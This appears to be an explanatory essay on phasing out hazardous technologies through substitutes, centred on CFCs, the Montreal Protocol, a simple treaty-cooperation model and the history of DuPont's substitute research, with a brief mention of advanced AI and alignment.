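# Developing substitutes for hazardous technologies: how alternatives made phase-outs possible, and whether this could work for advanced AI

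## What a substitute is and how it differs from other ways to reduce risk

Substituting for a hazardous technology means giving people something else that does the same job with less risk, then withdrawing the hazardous technology. The best-known example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays for much of the twentieth century. They turned out to destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use of CFCs, and by 1992 they had agreed to end it almost entirely. Some people now hope that a substitute could similarly help avoid the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Whether one exists depends a good deal on what counts as a substitute.

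A household refrigerator pumps a fluid around a closed circuit. The fluid boils in the pipes inside the cabinet, which draws heat out of the food, and condenses in the pipes at the back, which releases the heat into the kitchen. Keeping food cold is the refrigerator's function, the job people use it for, and using a CFC as the fluid is one means of doing it. The hazard is the harm the technology can do. In this case, the CFC leaks from a cracked pipe or escapes at the scrapyard, and eventually damages the ozone layer. A substitute is a technology or practice that performs the same function with less risk, though it may still carry some. CFCs themselves came into kitchens as the safe replacement for gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which poison people when they leak.

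### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

A substitute for the CFC in refrigerators, such as another fluid or another way to preserve food, removes the need for it. Other measures reduce the harm while refrigerators still use CFC. Engineers can build refrigerators that leak less, and technicians can collect the gas before a refrigerator is scrapped. People can also protect themselves against the extra ultraviolet light with hats, sunscreen and earlier treatment of skin cancer.

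*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how governments might steer innovation, divides technologies that reduce risk into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg, a co-author, explains the three kinds in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the risky technology so that it does less harm. His examples include carbon capture on a fossil-fuel power station and the permissive action link, a lock against unauthorised use that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies lower the risk without modifying the risky technology. Substitutes "achieve the same benefits or ends as a risky technology while featuring less risk", and he lists clean energy and the replacements for ozone-depleting substances among them.

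The line between safety and defence is blurrier than the definitions imply. Sandberg classes seat belts, airbags and crumple zones as defence because they add features without changing the car's basic technology, although a crumple zone is a fairly deep change to the car's body. The distinction between these two categories and substitutes matters more here. Safety and defensive technologies leave the hazardous technology in use, so the protection has to keep working and people have to keep caring about it. Sandberg notes that the American military resented the locks on its weapons, lagged for years in implementing them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. He thinks that safety features often achieve little when engineers add them late. A substitute removes the need for continued protection once the old technology is gone. But unlike a seat belt, it has to do the old technology's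 job well enough for users to accept it.

All of this is part of a broader strategy called differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it as "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), though Sandberg traces the concept to Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued in 2002 that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, the world probably cannot prevent its development, because too many independent powers would have to comply and nobody could watch them all. He thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He allowed that a leaky ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, because a small amount of smuggled CFCs does only a little damage, but he thought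 a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology were a self-replicating machine that can live off the natural environment.

There is little about substitutes in that early version. In biology, the technologies Bostrom wanted to speed up were mostly defensive or medical (vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors). The closest thing to a substitute is an aside about reaching superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the human) by "uploading", or copying human minds into computers, instead of through artificial intelligence.

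Sandbrink and colleagues give substitutes the same standing as other ways to reduce risk, and use low-emission technologies that can replace fossil fuels as their model. In the original 2022 abstract of their paper, they added that the strategy may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, as it was with CFCs. Substitutes can also be developed early, before anyone depends on the riskier method. For example, researchers have proposed vaccines for wild animals that are carried by a live virus and spread from animal to animal. Sandberg suggests that delivering them without a virus could achieve the same end with less danger.

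Both works name AI as a field for the strategy, but the remedy Sandberg describes for it is alignment, the attempt to build AI systems whose own aims are safe. Alignment is a safety technology by his definitions, and he offers no substitute for powerful AI.

### Drop-in, redesigned and not-in-kind substitutes

Substitutes differ in how much else has to change along with them. A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment with little or no alteration. HCFC-22 came close to this in foam packaging. Manufacturers had used CFCs to blow the bubbles in plastic foam, and in 1988 the US Food and Drug Administration approved HCFC-22, a related chemical, for fast-food foams and grocery display packaging (Dugoua 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*).

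Replacing the refrigerant in refrigerators was harder. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 in many of them, does not mix with the mineral oil that lubricated the old compressors, so manufacturers had to change the oil and adapt the machine to it. Substitution that requires redesigned equipment tends to happen as fast as people replace their machines, unless somebody pays to convert the old ones.

A not-in-kind alternative does the job in a different way or removes the need for it. The standard example is the pump-action spray, which uses finger pressure instead of a propellant gas to produce the mist. The economist Dugoua describes the early moves away from CFC aerosols in the United States as costing essentially nothing, because cheap physical alternatives like this existed and needed no significant research.

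Which of these a designer finds depends on how she describes the function. In *Advancing Safer Alternatives Through Functional Substitution*, Tickner, Schifano and colleagues distinguish what a molecule does chemically, what purpose it serves in a particular product, and what broad service the user wants. If a refrigerator needs "a fluid that does not burn and boils at about minus 30 degrees Celsius", only a handful of molecules qualify, most of them similar to CFCs. If the function is "a cold cabinet", other fluids and other cooling machines also qualify. If it is "food that stays fit to eat", so do canning, drying and a shorter trip from the farm. At this broadest level, the designer can also ask whether anybody needs the function at all. Tickner and colleagues give the example of antibacterial additives in hand soap, where ordinary soap and water may work as well in most cases.

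The wide view makes alternatives harder to compare. Comparing one gas with another is fairly easy, but comparing a gas with a different way of preserving food means weighing energy, money and materials that have no common measure. The narrow view, however, is known to lead people to substitutes that are little safer. When regulators restricted some of the chlorinated solvents that workshops used to clean grease off metal parts, the workshops, mostly small and medium-sized firms, looked for other chemicals of equal performance and similar cost, and many of those turned out to have similar toxicity. Tickner and colleagues report that the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Institute started instead from the job of getting grease off metal, and looked into water-based cleaning, ultrasonic cleaning, and methods of cutting the metal that leave no grease to remove. ECHA, the European Union's chemicals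 agency, similarly warns companies that a drop-in replacement with a similar structure is often the easiest to adopt but not always much safer. The similarity that lets a new chemical work in the same machine may well make it harmful in the same way.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers valued CFCs because the gases did not burn, corrode metal or poison anyone at ordinary concentrations. CFCs were also cheap to make and liquefied under modest pressure. Their use therefore spread from refrigerators to air conditioners, aerosol cans, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic parts.

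Their stability was also the problem. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks a CFC molecule down, and rain does not wash it out, so over years it drifts up into the stratosphere, where most of the world's ozone is. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland set out what could happen next. Ultraviolet light, much stronger at that height than on the ground, knocks a chlorine atom off the CFC. The chlorine then reacts with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms (O), which are also present there:

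Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

When the two lines are added together, the chlorine cancels out, and one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom have become two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is a catalyst and is not used up, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. According to Dugoua, the expected consequences are more skin cancer, more cataracts and probably poorer harvests and fisheries.

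The same chemistry explains the two main families of chemical replacement. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but they also contain hydrogen. Reactive molecules in the lower atmosphere can attack the hydrogen, so most of the gas breaks up before it reaches the stratosphere. Kilogram for kilogram, HCFC-22 does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone as the worst CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine, though they warm the climate.

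### What the Montreal Protocol required

In September 1987 governments concluded the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits ozone-depleting substances. Its original text, printed in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), capped each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The treaty weighted each substance by its power to destroy ozone, so a country could use more of one CFC if it used correspondingly less of another. The limits for the five main CFCs began with a freeze at the 1986 level and were to fall to 80 per cent of that level in 1993 and 50 per cent in 1998. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per head could take each step ten years later. Halons, the related gases used in fire extinguishers, faced only a freeze.

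That schedule does not reach zero, although the negotiators named elimination as the ultimate objective in the preamble. They did provide a way to get there. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, expert panels would review the science and the available technology, and the parties could then tighten the limits. If the parties could not reach consensus, they could adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. The decision then bound every party, including those that had voted against it.

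They used this power twice. The first revision, in the United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990), set 2000 as the date for CFCs to reach zero. The second, in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992), moved the date to 1996.

| Ceiling, as a share of the 1986 level | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
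| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| 80% | July 1993 | – | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | – |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | – |
| Zero | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

So within five years, the parties had set a deadline for ending CFCs that fell two and a half years before the original deadline for halving them. The phase-out had two exceptions. Producers could still make up to 15 per cent of their 1986 output to meet the basic needs of developing countries, and the Copenhagen text exempts uses that the parties agree are essential.

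The new CFC dates set at London and Copenhagen were legally "adjustments", though people often call them amendments, which both meetings also adopted. An amendment can bring new substances under control, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. Adjustments needed no ratification, and according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* the Copenhagen ones came into force for all parties on 22 September 1993. At Copenhagen the parties also placed controls on HCFCs, so one of the substitutes for CFCs was already being phased out itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced the HCFC controls the same week in a press release, *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1992).

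The 1987 Montreal Protocol promotes safety technologies as well as substitutes. Article 9, in the HMSO text, commits the parties to cooperate in research on ways to contain, recover, recycle and destroy the controlled substances. These are safety technologies in Sandberg's sense. The article also commits the parties to research on alternatives to the substances and to the products that contain them, so a pump spray could count as an alternative as well as a new propellant gas.

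### The other cases and the question they share

CFCs are the best-documented case, but there are others. Match factories gave up white phosphorus, which rotted their workers' jawbones. Refiners took lead out of petrol, and farmers lost pesticides that poisoned people or lingered in the environment. Fire-safety engineers had to replace halons. Operators of research reactors have been moving from weapons-grade uranium to fuel that is of little use for a bomb, and hospitals from radioactive sources to machines that make radiation only when switched on. These technologies have little in common in their functions or hazards, but they raise the same question of whether a substitute must exist before the rule or whether the rule can prompt its development. Scholars still dispute the answer even for CFCs. If the substitute has to come first, a government facing a dangerous technology with no replacement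 should fund research and wait. If a credible rule can bring about the substitute, waiting wastes the government's best tool, though acting early risks reaching the deadline without a replacement.

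## How a substitute changes the decision to give up a technology

A government that gives up a hazardous technology loses what the technology did for its people but spares the world some harm. When the harm crosses borders, as it did with CFCs, most of that benefit goes to other countries. A substitute reduces the loss without much changing the benefit. A simple model shows how much this can change the decision, and how a ban that would leave everybody better off can still fail because each country hopes the others will carry it out.

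### A model with twenty countries

Suppose N countries each use one unit of a hazardous technology. Each unit is worth v to its user and does harm d to every country, including the user. A country that stops using the technology loses v if there is no substitute, but only c if there is one, where c covers the extra expense and anything the substitute does less well.

A country acting alone compares c with d, the harm it spares itself by stopping, and stops if c is smaller. Countries acting together compare c with N × d, the harm that one unit does to all of them, and they all gain from stopping if c is smaller. Without a substitute, v replaces c in both comparisons.

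Let v be 50, d be 1 and N be 20. If every country uses the technology, each gets 50 from its own unit and suffers harm of 20, which leaves it with 30. The table shows what each country ends up with in other situations.

| | No substitute | Substitute, c = 10 | Substitute, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 countries continue | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All 20 stop | 0 | 40 | 49.2 |
| One continues while the other 19 stop (its own result) | 49 | 49 | 49 |

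With no substitute, even a perfectly enforced ban would lower every country's payoff from 30 to 0, so countries would be right to refuse it however much they trusted one another. When c, the cost of switching, is 10, every country is better off if all switch than if none do. But a country that keeps the old technology while the other nineteen give it up gets 49 instead of 40. It gains the same 9 whatever the others do, because switching costs it 10 and spares it only 1 in harm. Economists call this free-riding. When c is 0.8, switching costs a country less than the harm it avoids, so each country switches without a treaty.

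Once there is a substitute, the comparison no longer depends on v. The enormous value people placed on refrigeration was no reason to keep CFCs if another fluid could keep food cold for slightly more money. The substitute can even be noticeably worse than the original. At c = 10, a country loses a fifth of the old technology's value, but switching is still worthwhile if every country does it. Harm from the substitute itself can make switching not worthwhile. If each unit of the substitute did 0.6 of harm to every country, switching would spare each of them only 0.4, the joint threshold would fall from 20 to 8, and a substitute at c = 10 would no longer be worth adopting.

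The model assumes that harm adds up unit by unit, which is about right for a gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere. That assumption is wrong for a technology like Bostrom's self-replicating machine, where one breach does all the damage. Suppose a single remaining user exposes every country to the full 20 units of harm. If nineteen countries have stopped, the last one would lose 10 units by stopping but spare itself 20, so it has no reason to free-ride. But stopping gains a country nothing if even one other carries on, so the difficulty is trusting all the others to stop.

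### Treaties that nobody can enforce

In the cases in the table's middle column, a treaty could do some good, but countries are also tempted to stay out. Barrett (1994), in *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, argued that an environmental treaty has to be self-enforcing because no third party can make sovereign states keep it. This means roughly that no member does better by leaving and no outsider does better by joining. He built two models. The first works out at the same time how many countries sign, what they agree to and how the others respond. The second is an indefinitely repeated game in which countries can punish a defector, but only in ways they would still want to carry out when the time came. In both models, when many countries share the resource, a treaty can achieve little more than countries would without one.

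The twenty-country example shows why. Suppose that the members of a treaty switch only if doing so leaves them better off as a group. With c at 10, ten members only break even, since each pays 10 and avoids 10 in harm through their combined cuts. With eleven members, each gains 1. All eleven stay, because if one left, the other ten would have no reason to continue, the treaty would collapse, and the leaver would end up with 30 instead of 31. A twelfth country does better by staying out, because the eleven carry on without it and it gets 41, against 32 if it joins. The treaty therefore stops at eleven members and achieves 110 of the 200 units of gain possible with full cooperation. With 200 countries, it would still stop at eleven and would achieve about 5.5 per cent of the possible gain.

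*A Theory of International Co-operation* shows that in a linear game much like this one, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation ranges from fewer than three to 200 or more, depending on the problem. But a self-enforcing treaty can hold 200 or so countries together only when the gains from cooperating are small. Likewise, if c is 19 in the example, the stable treaty includes all twenty countries, because it would collapse if any one of them left, but each country gains only 1 from it.

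A better substitute may not solve the problem by itself, and in this model it can reduce what the treaty achieves. If c falls from 10 to 5, six members are enough to make switching worthwhile, so the stable treaty has six members and the other fourteen countries stay out. Full cooperation would now bring 300 units of gain instead of 200, but the treaty delivers 90 instead of 110 because the cheaper substitute has made free-riding safer. Every country switches only when c drops below 1, and at that point they would do so without a treaty.

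Barrett's 1994 models also imply that a treaty attracts every country only when it has little to add, though full participation goes with low costs in these models and with high costs in the linear example. As Dugoua explains them, large coalitions form only when cutting pollution is cheap, which is also when countries would do most of it without a treaty. Economists have often used the Montreal Protocol as the illustration, arguing that nearly every country joined because the treaty required little that they would not have done anyway.

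### Trade restrictions

Barrett himself suggested another explanation for the Protocol's success in a 1999 essay comparing it with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. He argued that Montreal's trade measures had solved the enforcement problem. The parties restricted trade in ozone-depleting substances with countries outside the treaty. They also threatened to ban trade in products made with those substances, which could have included electronics whose circuit boards were cleaned with a CFC.

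If this is added to the middle case, a country that stays outside while the other nineteen switch still saves 10 and suffers 1 from its own unit, but it also loses 10 in trade. It ends up with 39, compared with 40 if it joins, so the agreement holds. In general, a country joins if c is less than d plus the trade loss.

The penalty works here because a tolerable substitute already exists. With no substitute, a trade loss of 10 would leave an outsider with 39 and a member with 0, so no country would stay in. The penalty would have to exceed 49 to keep them all in, and the treaty they enforced would make every one of them worse off. Each reduction in c lowers the penalty members need to threaten. With a trade penalty in place, a cheaper substitute also makes joining more attractive relative to staying out, so the awkward result of the last section no longer holds.

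A country outside the treaty loses much only if most of its trading partners are inside. Suppose the loss grows in proportion to membership and reaches 10 when all nineteen other countries have joined. A country then gains by joining only if it expects at least eighteen of the others to be in. There are two stable outcomes, one with every country in the treaty and one with none, and the hard part is getting from the second to the first. CFC production was concentrated, which helped. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), a case study of the treaty's incentives, cites a count of only 15 manufacturers of ozone-depleting substances at the time of the first concern about the ozone hole. Once their governments had joined, a country outside would have had trouble buying the chemicals. The governments also joined at about the same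 time. According to Dugoua, all the high-income countries ratified between April and December 1988.

Trade restrictions also limit what economists call leakage. If a factory closes in a member country and reopens in a non-member, the members have paid c without reducing total emissions. The owner has much less reason to move the factory if it could no longer sell to the members.

The threat to cut off trade with countries outside the treaty has to be believable, since members lose that trade too. They lose almost nothing if nearly every country joins, but if half the world stays out, the loss is large and they may not carry out the threat. It's hard to tell from the history how much effect the restrictions had, because the parties soon began to offer money as well. The Stimson Center calls the possible loss of trade a significant incentive to join and comply. Wagner, an economist who estimated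 models of how countries decide to join treaties, argued in 2016 that the restrictions promoted full participation.

### Paying for conversion

Real countries, unlike those in the model, are not identical. Suppose that five of the twenty have little capital and would each have to pay 15 to switch. Each would stay out, because doing so saves it 15 and loses it only 11, of which 1 is harm from its own unit and 10 is lost trade. If the other fifteen countries paid each of them 5, they would join. The payments would total 25, or less than 2 per paying country, and would spare each paying country 5 units of harm.

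The Montreal Protocol's parties made roughly this bargain in London in 1990. An amendment committed them to meet developing countries' agreed incremental costs, the extra cost of complying with the treaty. It also required the rapid transfer of the best available substitutes. The Multilateral Fund pays to convert factories, train technicians and customs officers, and run the national offices that administer the controls. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee. A decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can control the Fund alone.

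According to the Stimson Center, the Fund's money was a critical factor in getting more countries to sign, including China. India had worried about depending on richer countries for technology, while those countries worried about their companies' patents. The negotiators therefore had to deal with who would own the substitute as well as who would pay for it.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the Fund had allocated $4.5 billion by June 2026 to 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Governments had pledged $5.14 billion by 2025, and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion. These totals cover halons, HCFCs, HFCs and other chemicals as well as CFCs. For 1991 to 2011, which spans the developing countries' CFC phase-out, the Fund's listed budgets add up to about $3.2 billion. That is small compared with the value of refrigeration to those countries, as we would expect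 if the Fund was paying for c and not v.

Donors still have to agree on how much to pay, and each would like the others to pay more. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), a news report on the negotiations, the treaty's technology and economics panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.230 billion to $1.692 billion for 2027 to 2029, mostly to phase out HCFCs and reduce HFCs. The parties settled on $695 million, or 41 to 57 per cent of the estimated need. allAfrica reported afterwards that only $360 million of this was new money and the rest was unspent funding from earlier years.

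### Did the United States need a treaty?

Some scholars think the Montreal Protocol belonged, at least for the United States, in the right-hand column of the table, where a country stops for its own sake. In 1987 the Environmental Protection Agency concluded that the benefits of controlling CFCs, mostly cancers avoided, far exceeded the costs to industry. Dugoua reports that the economists Murdoch and Sandler built on this finding in 1997, arguing that some countries, particularly the United States, signed because it cost them little.

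The legal scholar Cass Sunstein took a similar view in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He explained the different fates of the two treaties largely by what the United States stood to gain from each. The Montreal Protocol was expected to bring Americans large benefits at modest cost, while the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States never ratified, was not. He added that "an international agreement was largely in the interest of American manufacturers", because they had already begun moving to safer alternatives. Dugoua disputes that last claim.

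Trade restrictions could also work better under the Montreal Protocol than under Kyoto. CFCs were used in a fairly narrow range of goods, which customs officers could list. Almost all traded goods take fossil fuel to make or move, so a similar restriction on greenhouse gases would cover most of world trade. Kyoto's negotiators therefore had a weaker penalty to set against a higher c.

If c really was below d for the United States, it should have given up CFCs without waiting for other countries. It did so in 1978 for aerosols, where switching cost almost nothing. But when the Environmental Protection Agency proposed freezing the other uses in 1980, American industry blocked the plan, and Congress did not legislate for them until 1990. This counts against the idea that the whole phase-out was always in the country's interest, but it isn't conclusive. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985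 raised estimates of d, so c may not have seemed below d in 1980. Even if it did, the government could easily have failed to act, because the costs fell on a few companies that knew exactly what they stood to lose, while the benefits went to millions of people who would never know they had avoided a skin cancer.

The 1987 treaty only required countries to halve their CFC use, and the first half was cheaper to give up than the second. A favourable estimate for the halving is therefore weak evidence of what it would have cost to give up the rest.

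### When the cost of stopping falls

The model's weakest assumption is that c is a fixed number the countries know before they decide. For CFCs, the cost of cutting use varied. Dugoua describes it, as it looked in 1987, as a curve that began low and flat and then grew steeper. Companies could make large savings by using the gases more carefully and recycling them, and for some uses another chemical was ready. Refrigeration and air conditioning were on the steep part of the curve, where nobody was sure what a replacement would cost.

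Earlier estimates had been discouraging. Around 1980 manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they closed their research programmes because they saw little sign that regulation was coming. In 1983 Shapiro and Warhit estimated that merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by between 500 and 1,000 per cent, depending on the compound. Such figures can overstate c, because the refrigerant accounts for a small part of a refrigerator's price, and even a gas that costs several times as much need not add much to it. But a government using the model in the early 1980s would have put in a high c and might well have concluded that it should wait.

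The manufacturers' decision to stop their research shows the flaw in that reasoning. They had little reason to spend money on lowering c unless they expected a rule, and the government had little reason to make one while c was high. Both could act sensibly, taking c as fixed, and go on indefinitely without a rule or a lower c.

Dugoua changes Barrett's model so that each further cut costs less as countries make more cuts. Suppose that every country uses the technology for two jobs, and that each job in each country does 1 unit of harm to all twenty countries. Replacing the technology costs each country 5 in the first job and 25 in the second. The countries would agree to end only the first use, since ending the second would cost each of them 25 and spare it only 20 units of harm. Now suppose that companies learn enough from replacing the first use to replace the second for 6. A second treaty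 would then leave each country better off by 14. The trade penalty of 10 would still be just large enough, because a country that left the treaty altogether would save 11 but lose 12, made up of the penalty and 2 units of harm from its own use.

This resembles what happened between 1987 and 1992, when the parties went from agreeing to halve CFCs to agreeing to phase them out completely. Dugoua argues that the modest first treaty gave companies a reason to research substitutes, which made the later treaties affordable. She finds that patents on CFC substitutes rose sharply after 1987. On her account, the 1987 negotiators chose terms they expected to cost little, but companies still had to do the research and development that would make those costs low.

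Her argument depends on the trade restrictions more than it may seem to. In the linear example, lowering c from 10 to 5 shrank the treaty from eleven members to six, so cheaper substitutes do not widen cooperation unless something also penalises the countries that stay out. The restrictions also affected research into substitutes. A company will invest in a replacement if it believes the old product will lose its market, and it has less reason to believe this if competitors in non-member countries can keep selling that product.

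A falling c also tempts countries to wait. If early movers pay for the research and everyone can use the results, a country that waits gets the substitute for less, so it can free-ride on innovation as well as on clean air. In a related model, Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2019) studied countries that invest in clean technology before deciding how much to pollute. Dugoua reports their finding that in the best sustainable arrangement, countries deliberately invest more than they otherwise would, because a country that already owns the clean technology gains less by breaking its promise. In the terms used here, the temptation to cheat is c minus d, and investing in the substitute beforehand reduces it.

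## Whether the CFC substitutes came before the ban or after it

Dugoua argues that the Montreal Protocol made CFC substitutes affordable. That argument would fail if companies already had them in 1987, and scholars disagree about whether they did. CFCs had many uses, their substitutes arrived at different times, and governments restricted CFCs in stages, so a substitute could easily come before one restriction and after another.

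### Early research and the aerosol ban

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, says in a 2011 account for Grist that after Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, any competent chemist could have listed a couple of dozen HCFCs and HFCs that would do less harm to ozone. Over the next few years, the laboratories of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and of rivals such as Britain's ICI confirmed that these chemicals could be made. They also took first measurements of properties such as vapour pressure, which affects how well a fluid works in existing refrigerators.

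DuPont publicly defended CFCs, telling Congress that regulators could safely wait two or three years for better science. It also pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont's customers moved faster than Congress. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer-goods company, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

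The federal ban came in December 1978, and its scope depended on which CFC uses had substitutes. According to *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997), regulators divided the uses into "nonessential" ones, which had substitutes, and essential ones, which they expected to be harder to control. They dealt with the nonessential uses, mainly aerosols, and left the rest for later.

DuPont had no substitute ready for aerosol makers. It had hoped to sell them a less damaging propellant, but a spokesman complained that the government's schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement". Aerosol makers did not need to wait for one, because they could use pumps, roll-on applicators and other propellants. A chemical company's view of whether a substitute exists may therefore be a poor guide to what its customers can do.

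Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at Montreal, considered these early bans very important. In a passage reprinted in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011), he wrote that they temporarily cut world CFC consumption by 30 per cent and proved to sceptical governments that controls were feasible, at least for aerosols. The bans also hurt American producers, who lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market and had more factories than they needed, while European companies kept selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the resulting low prices later made DuPont more willing to leave the business.

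### The end of the research and its revival

In 1979 DuPont issued a report on alternatives to CFCs. By Parson's summary, the alternatives were possible in principle, but every one had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. He thinks DuPont wanted its audience to conclude that developing them was very hard and might fail.

The Environmental Protection Agency proposed a freeze on CFC production in October 1980. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and Anne Gorsuch, his choice to run the agency, was unenthusiastic about further controls. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 then put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent, down from 10 to 15 per cent. By then DuPont and the other producers had ended their research on substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) cites trade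 press reports that DuPont had spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s. Richard Heckert, later the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

In 1977 Congress required the head of the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that he could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and so endanger public health. Two members of Congress tried to remove this duty in the early 1980s and failed. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency, and Pielke and Betsill argue that the lawsuit and its settlement prompted the United States to resume action on ozone. British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. So the threat of regulation returned without any progress on substitutes.

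In mid-1986 the agency held a workshop at which DuPont described the alternatives. According to Parson, the company had done no research since 1979 and repeated its assessment from that year. This time environmental advocates and officials took it as a hopeful sign that several more years of work and a higher price would probably make some of the chemicals usable. Parson thinks this helped the treaty negotiations a little.

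DuPont was also changing its mind about the risk. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. The industry's trade association endorsed mild international limits in August, and DuPont announced a change of position in September. It restarted its research on substitutes that year, before there was a treaty.

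Maxwell and Briscoe believe that profit mattered to DuPont at least as much as science. By then, DuPont earned little from ordinary CFCs. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals could build the plants to make them. But customers would not pay those prices while they could still buy CFCs, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont also had little to lose, because although it made about half of America's CFCs in 1986, they brought in only 2.2 per cent of its revenue.

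This did not mean that DuPont wanted the treaty it got. Parson says that American producers stepped up their research but protested loudly throughout the negotiations that they had accepted a freeze at most. In Benedick's account, which Dugoua summarises, the outcome depended on politics and was uncertain until the last minute. Reagan unexpectedly overruled opponents within his administration. Britain, the leading European opponent, gave up the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the Community's negotiators.

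On 15 March 1988 a panel of scientists that included McFarland reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, by up to 6 per cent in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont's senior managers accepted his and Steed's recommendation to stop making all CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company already sold some substitutes, including gases for blowing foam food packaging and solvents for cleaning electronic circuits. DuPont warned that if the remaining substitutes were late, people might have to redesign airtight buildings to let in breezes. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that company officials thought alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away.

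### Knowing a molecule and having a product

Much of the disagreement about which came first is about what counts as a substitute. Chemists patented members of the HCFC and HFC families in the 1930s. Before the treaty, producers made HCFC-22 on a large scale and HCFC-142b on a small scale. Dugoua therefore calls the replacements "new to the industry" rather than new to the world. For most of them, companies still had to learn how to make the chemical cheaply in bulk, whether it was safe, and how to adapt equipment to it.

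HFC-134a, the main replacement in refrigerators, took about fifteen years to get from the list of candidates to the market. *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, by the policy scholar Roger Pielke, gives the first two dates in the table. The forecasts of 1988 and 1989 are from Falkner, and the sales date is from ACHR News, a trade publication.

| | HFC-134a and related research | Rules on CFCs in refrigeration |
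|---|---|---|
| 1976 | DuPont identifies HFC-134a as a replacement | None |
| 1980 | DuPont patents a way to make it | United States proposes a freeze, which lapses |
| About 1981 | Producers end their research on alternatives | None |
| 1986 | DuPont restarts its research | Governments discuss limits |
| 1988 | Industry expects no commercial production before 1993 | Treaty of 1987 requires a halving by 1998 |
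| 1989 | DuPont promises commercial production by the end of 1990 | Governments discuss a complete phase-out |
| 1991 | DuPont introduces its first branded HFC refrigerants | Treaty, tightened in 1990, requires zero by 2000 |

The substitute came before the treaty if it is dated to 1976 or 1980, but a refrigerator maker could not have used it in 1987, when the treaty was signed. The 1980 patent covered a manufacturing process that DuPont chose not to develop further for about five years.

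The solvent CFC-113 is a clearer case of a substitute arriving late. Electronics companies used it to clean circuit boards and had argued that they could not easily do without it. Chemical companies thought it would be harder to replace than the main refrigerants. But in 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small Florida firm, Petroferm, announced that a solvent derived from natural materials could replace it. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. According to Falkner, world consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992. The new solvent was not an existing product of a CFC producer, and most of the electronics industry seems not to have looked for a substitute until it faced a deadline.

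### The claim that substitutes were ready

A common view is that CFC substitutes were available during the treaty negotiations, or that industry accepted cuts because it had made a breakthrough. Sunstein gives one version of this view when he says that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Dugoua also cites the economist Geoffrey Heal, writing in 2016, and the *New York Times*, which in 2002 credited the treaty's success largely to "readily available" substitutes.

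Substitutes were available before the ban for the cheap early cuts in aerosols and some foams. For refrigeration and air conditioning, however, DuPont officials were still asking for five more years in 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

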